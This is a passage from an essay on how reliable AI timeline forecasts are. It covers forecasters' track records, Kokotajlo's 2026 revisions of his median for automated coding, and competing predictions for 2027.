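A poor short-term record can make a forecaster look less reliable than they are. Cotra's first median for 2026 was several times too low after less than a year, but the error in time was modest, because a forecast of something that doubles every few months will miss by a large factor if it is even half a year late. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve within months or a few years. That record shows good habits, such as checking how often similar things have happened before, but those habits help less with an event that has no close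 precedent. Nobody has a record of forecasting AI twenty years ahead with anything like the precision that a median of 2047 suggests.

Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding by about two years between January and August 2026, and his group changed its dates again in November. Forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something important, but a reader who relies on the latest date should expect it to change by a similar amount within the next year, perhaps to a later date, as happened at the end of 2025.

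The forecasters' predictions for 2027 differ enough that events could show which is closer. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games.
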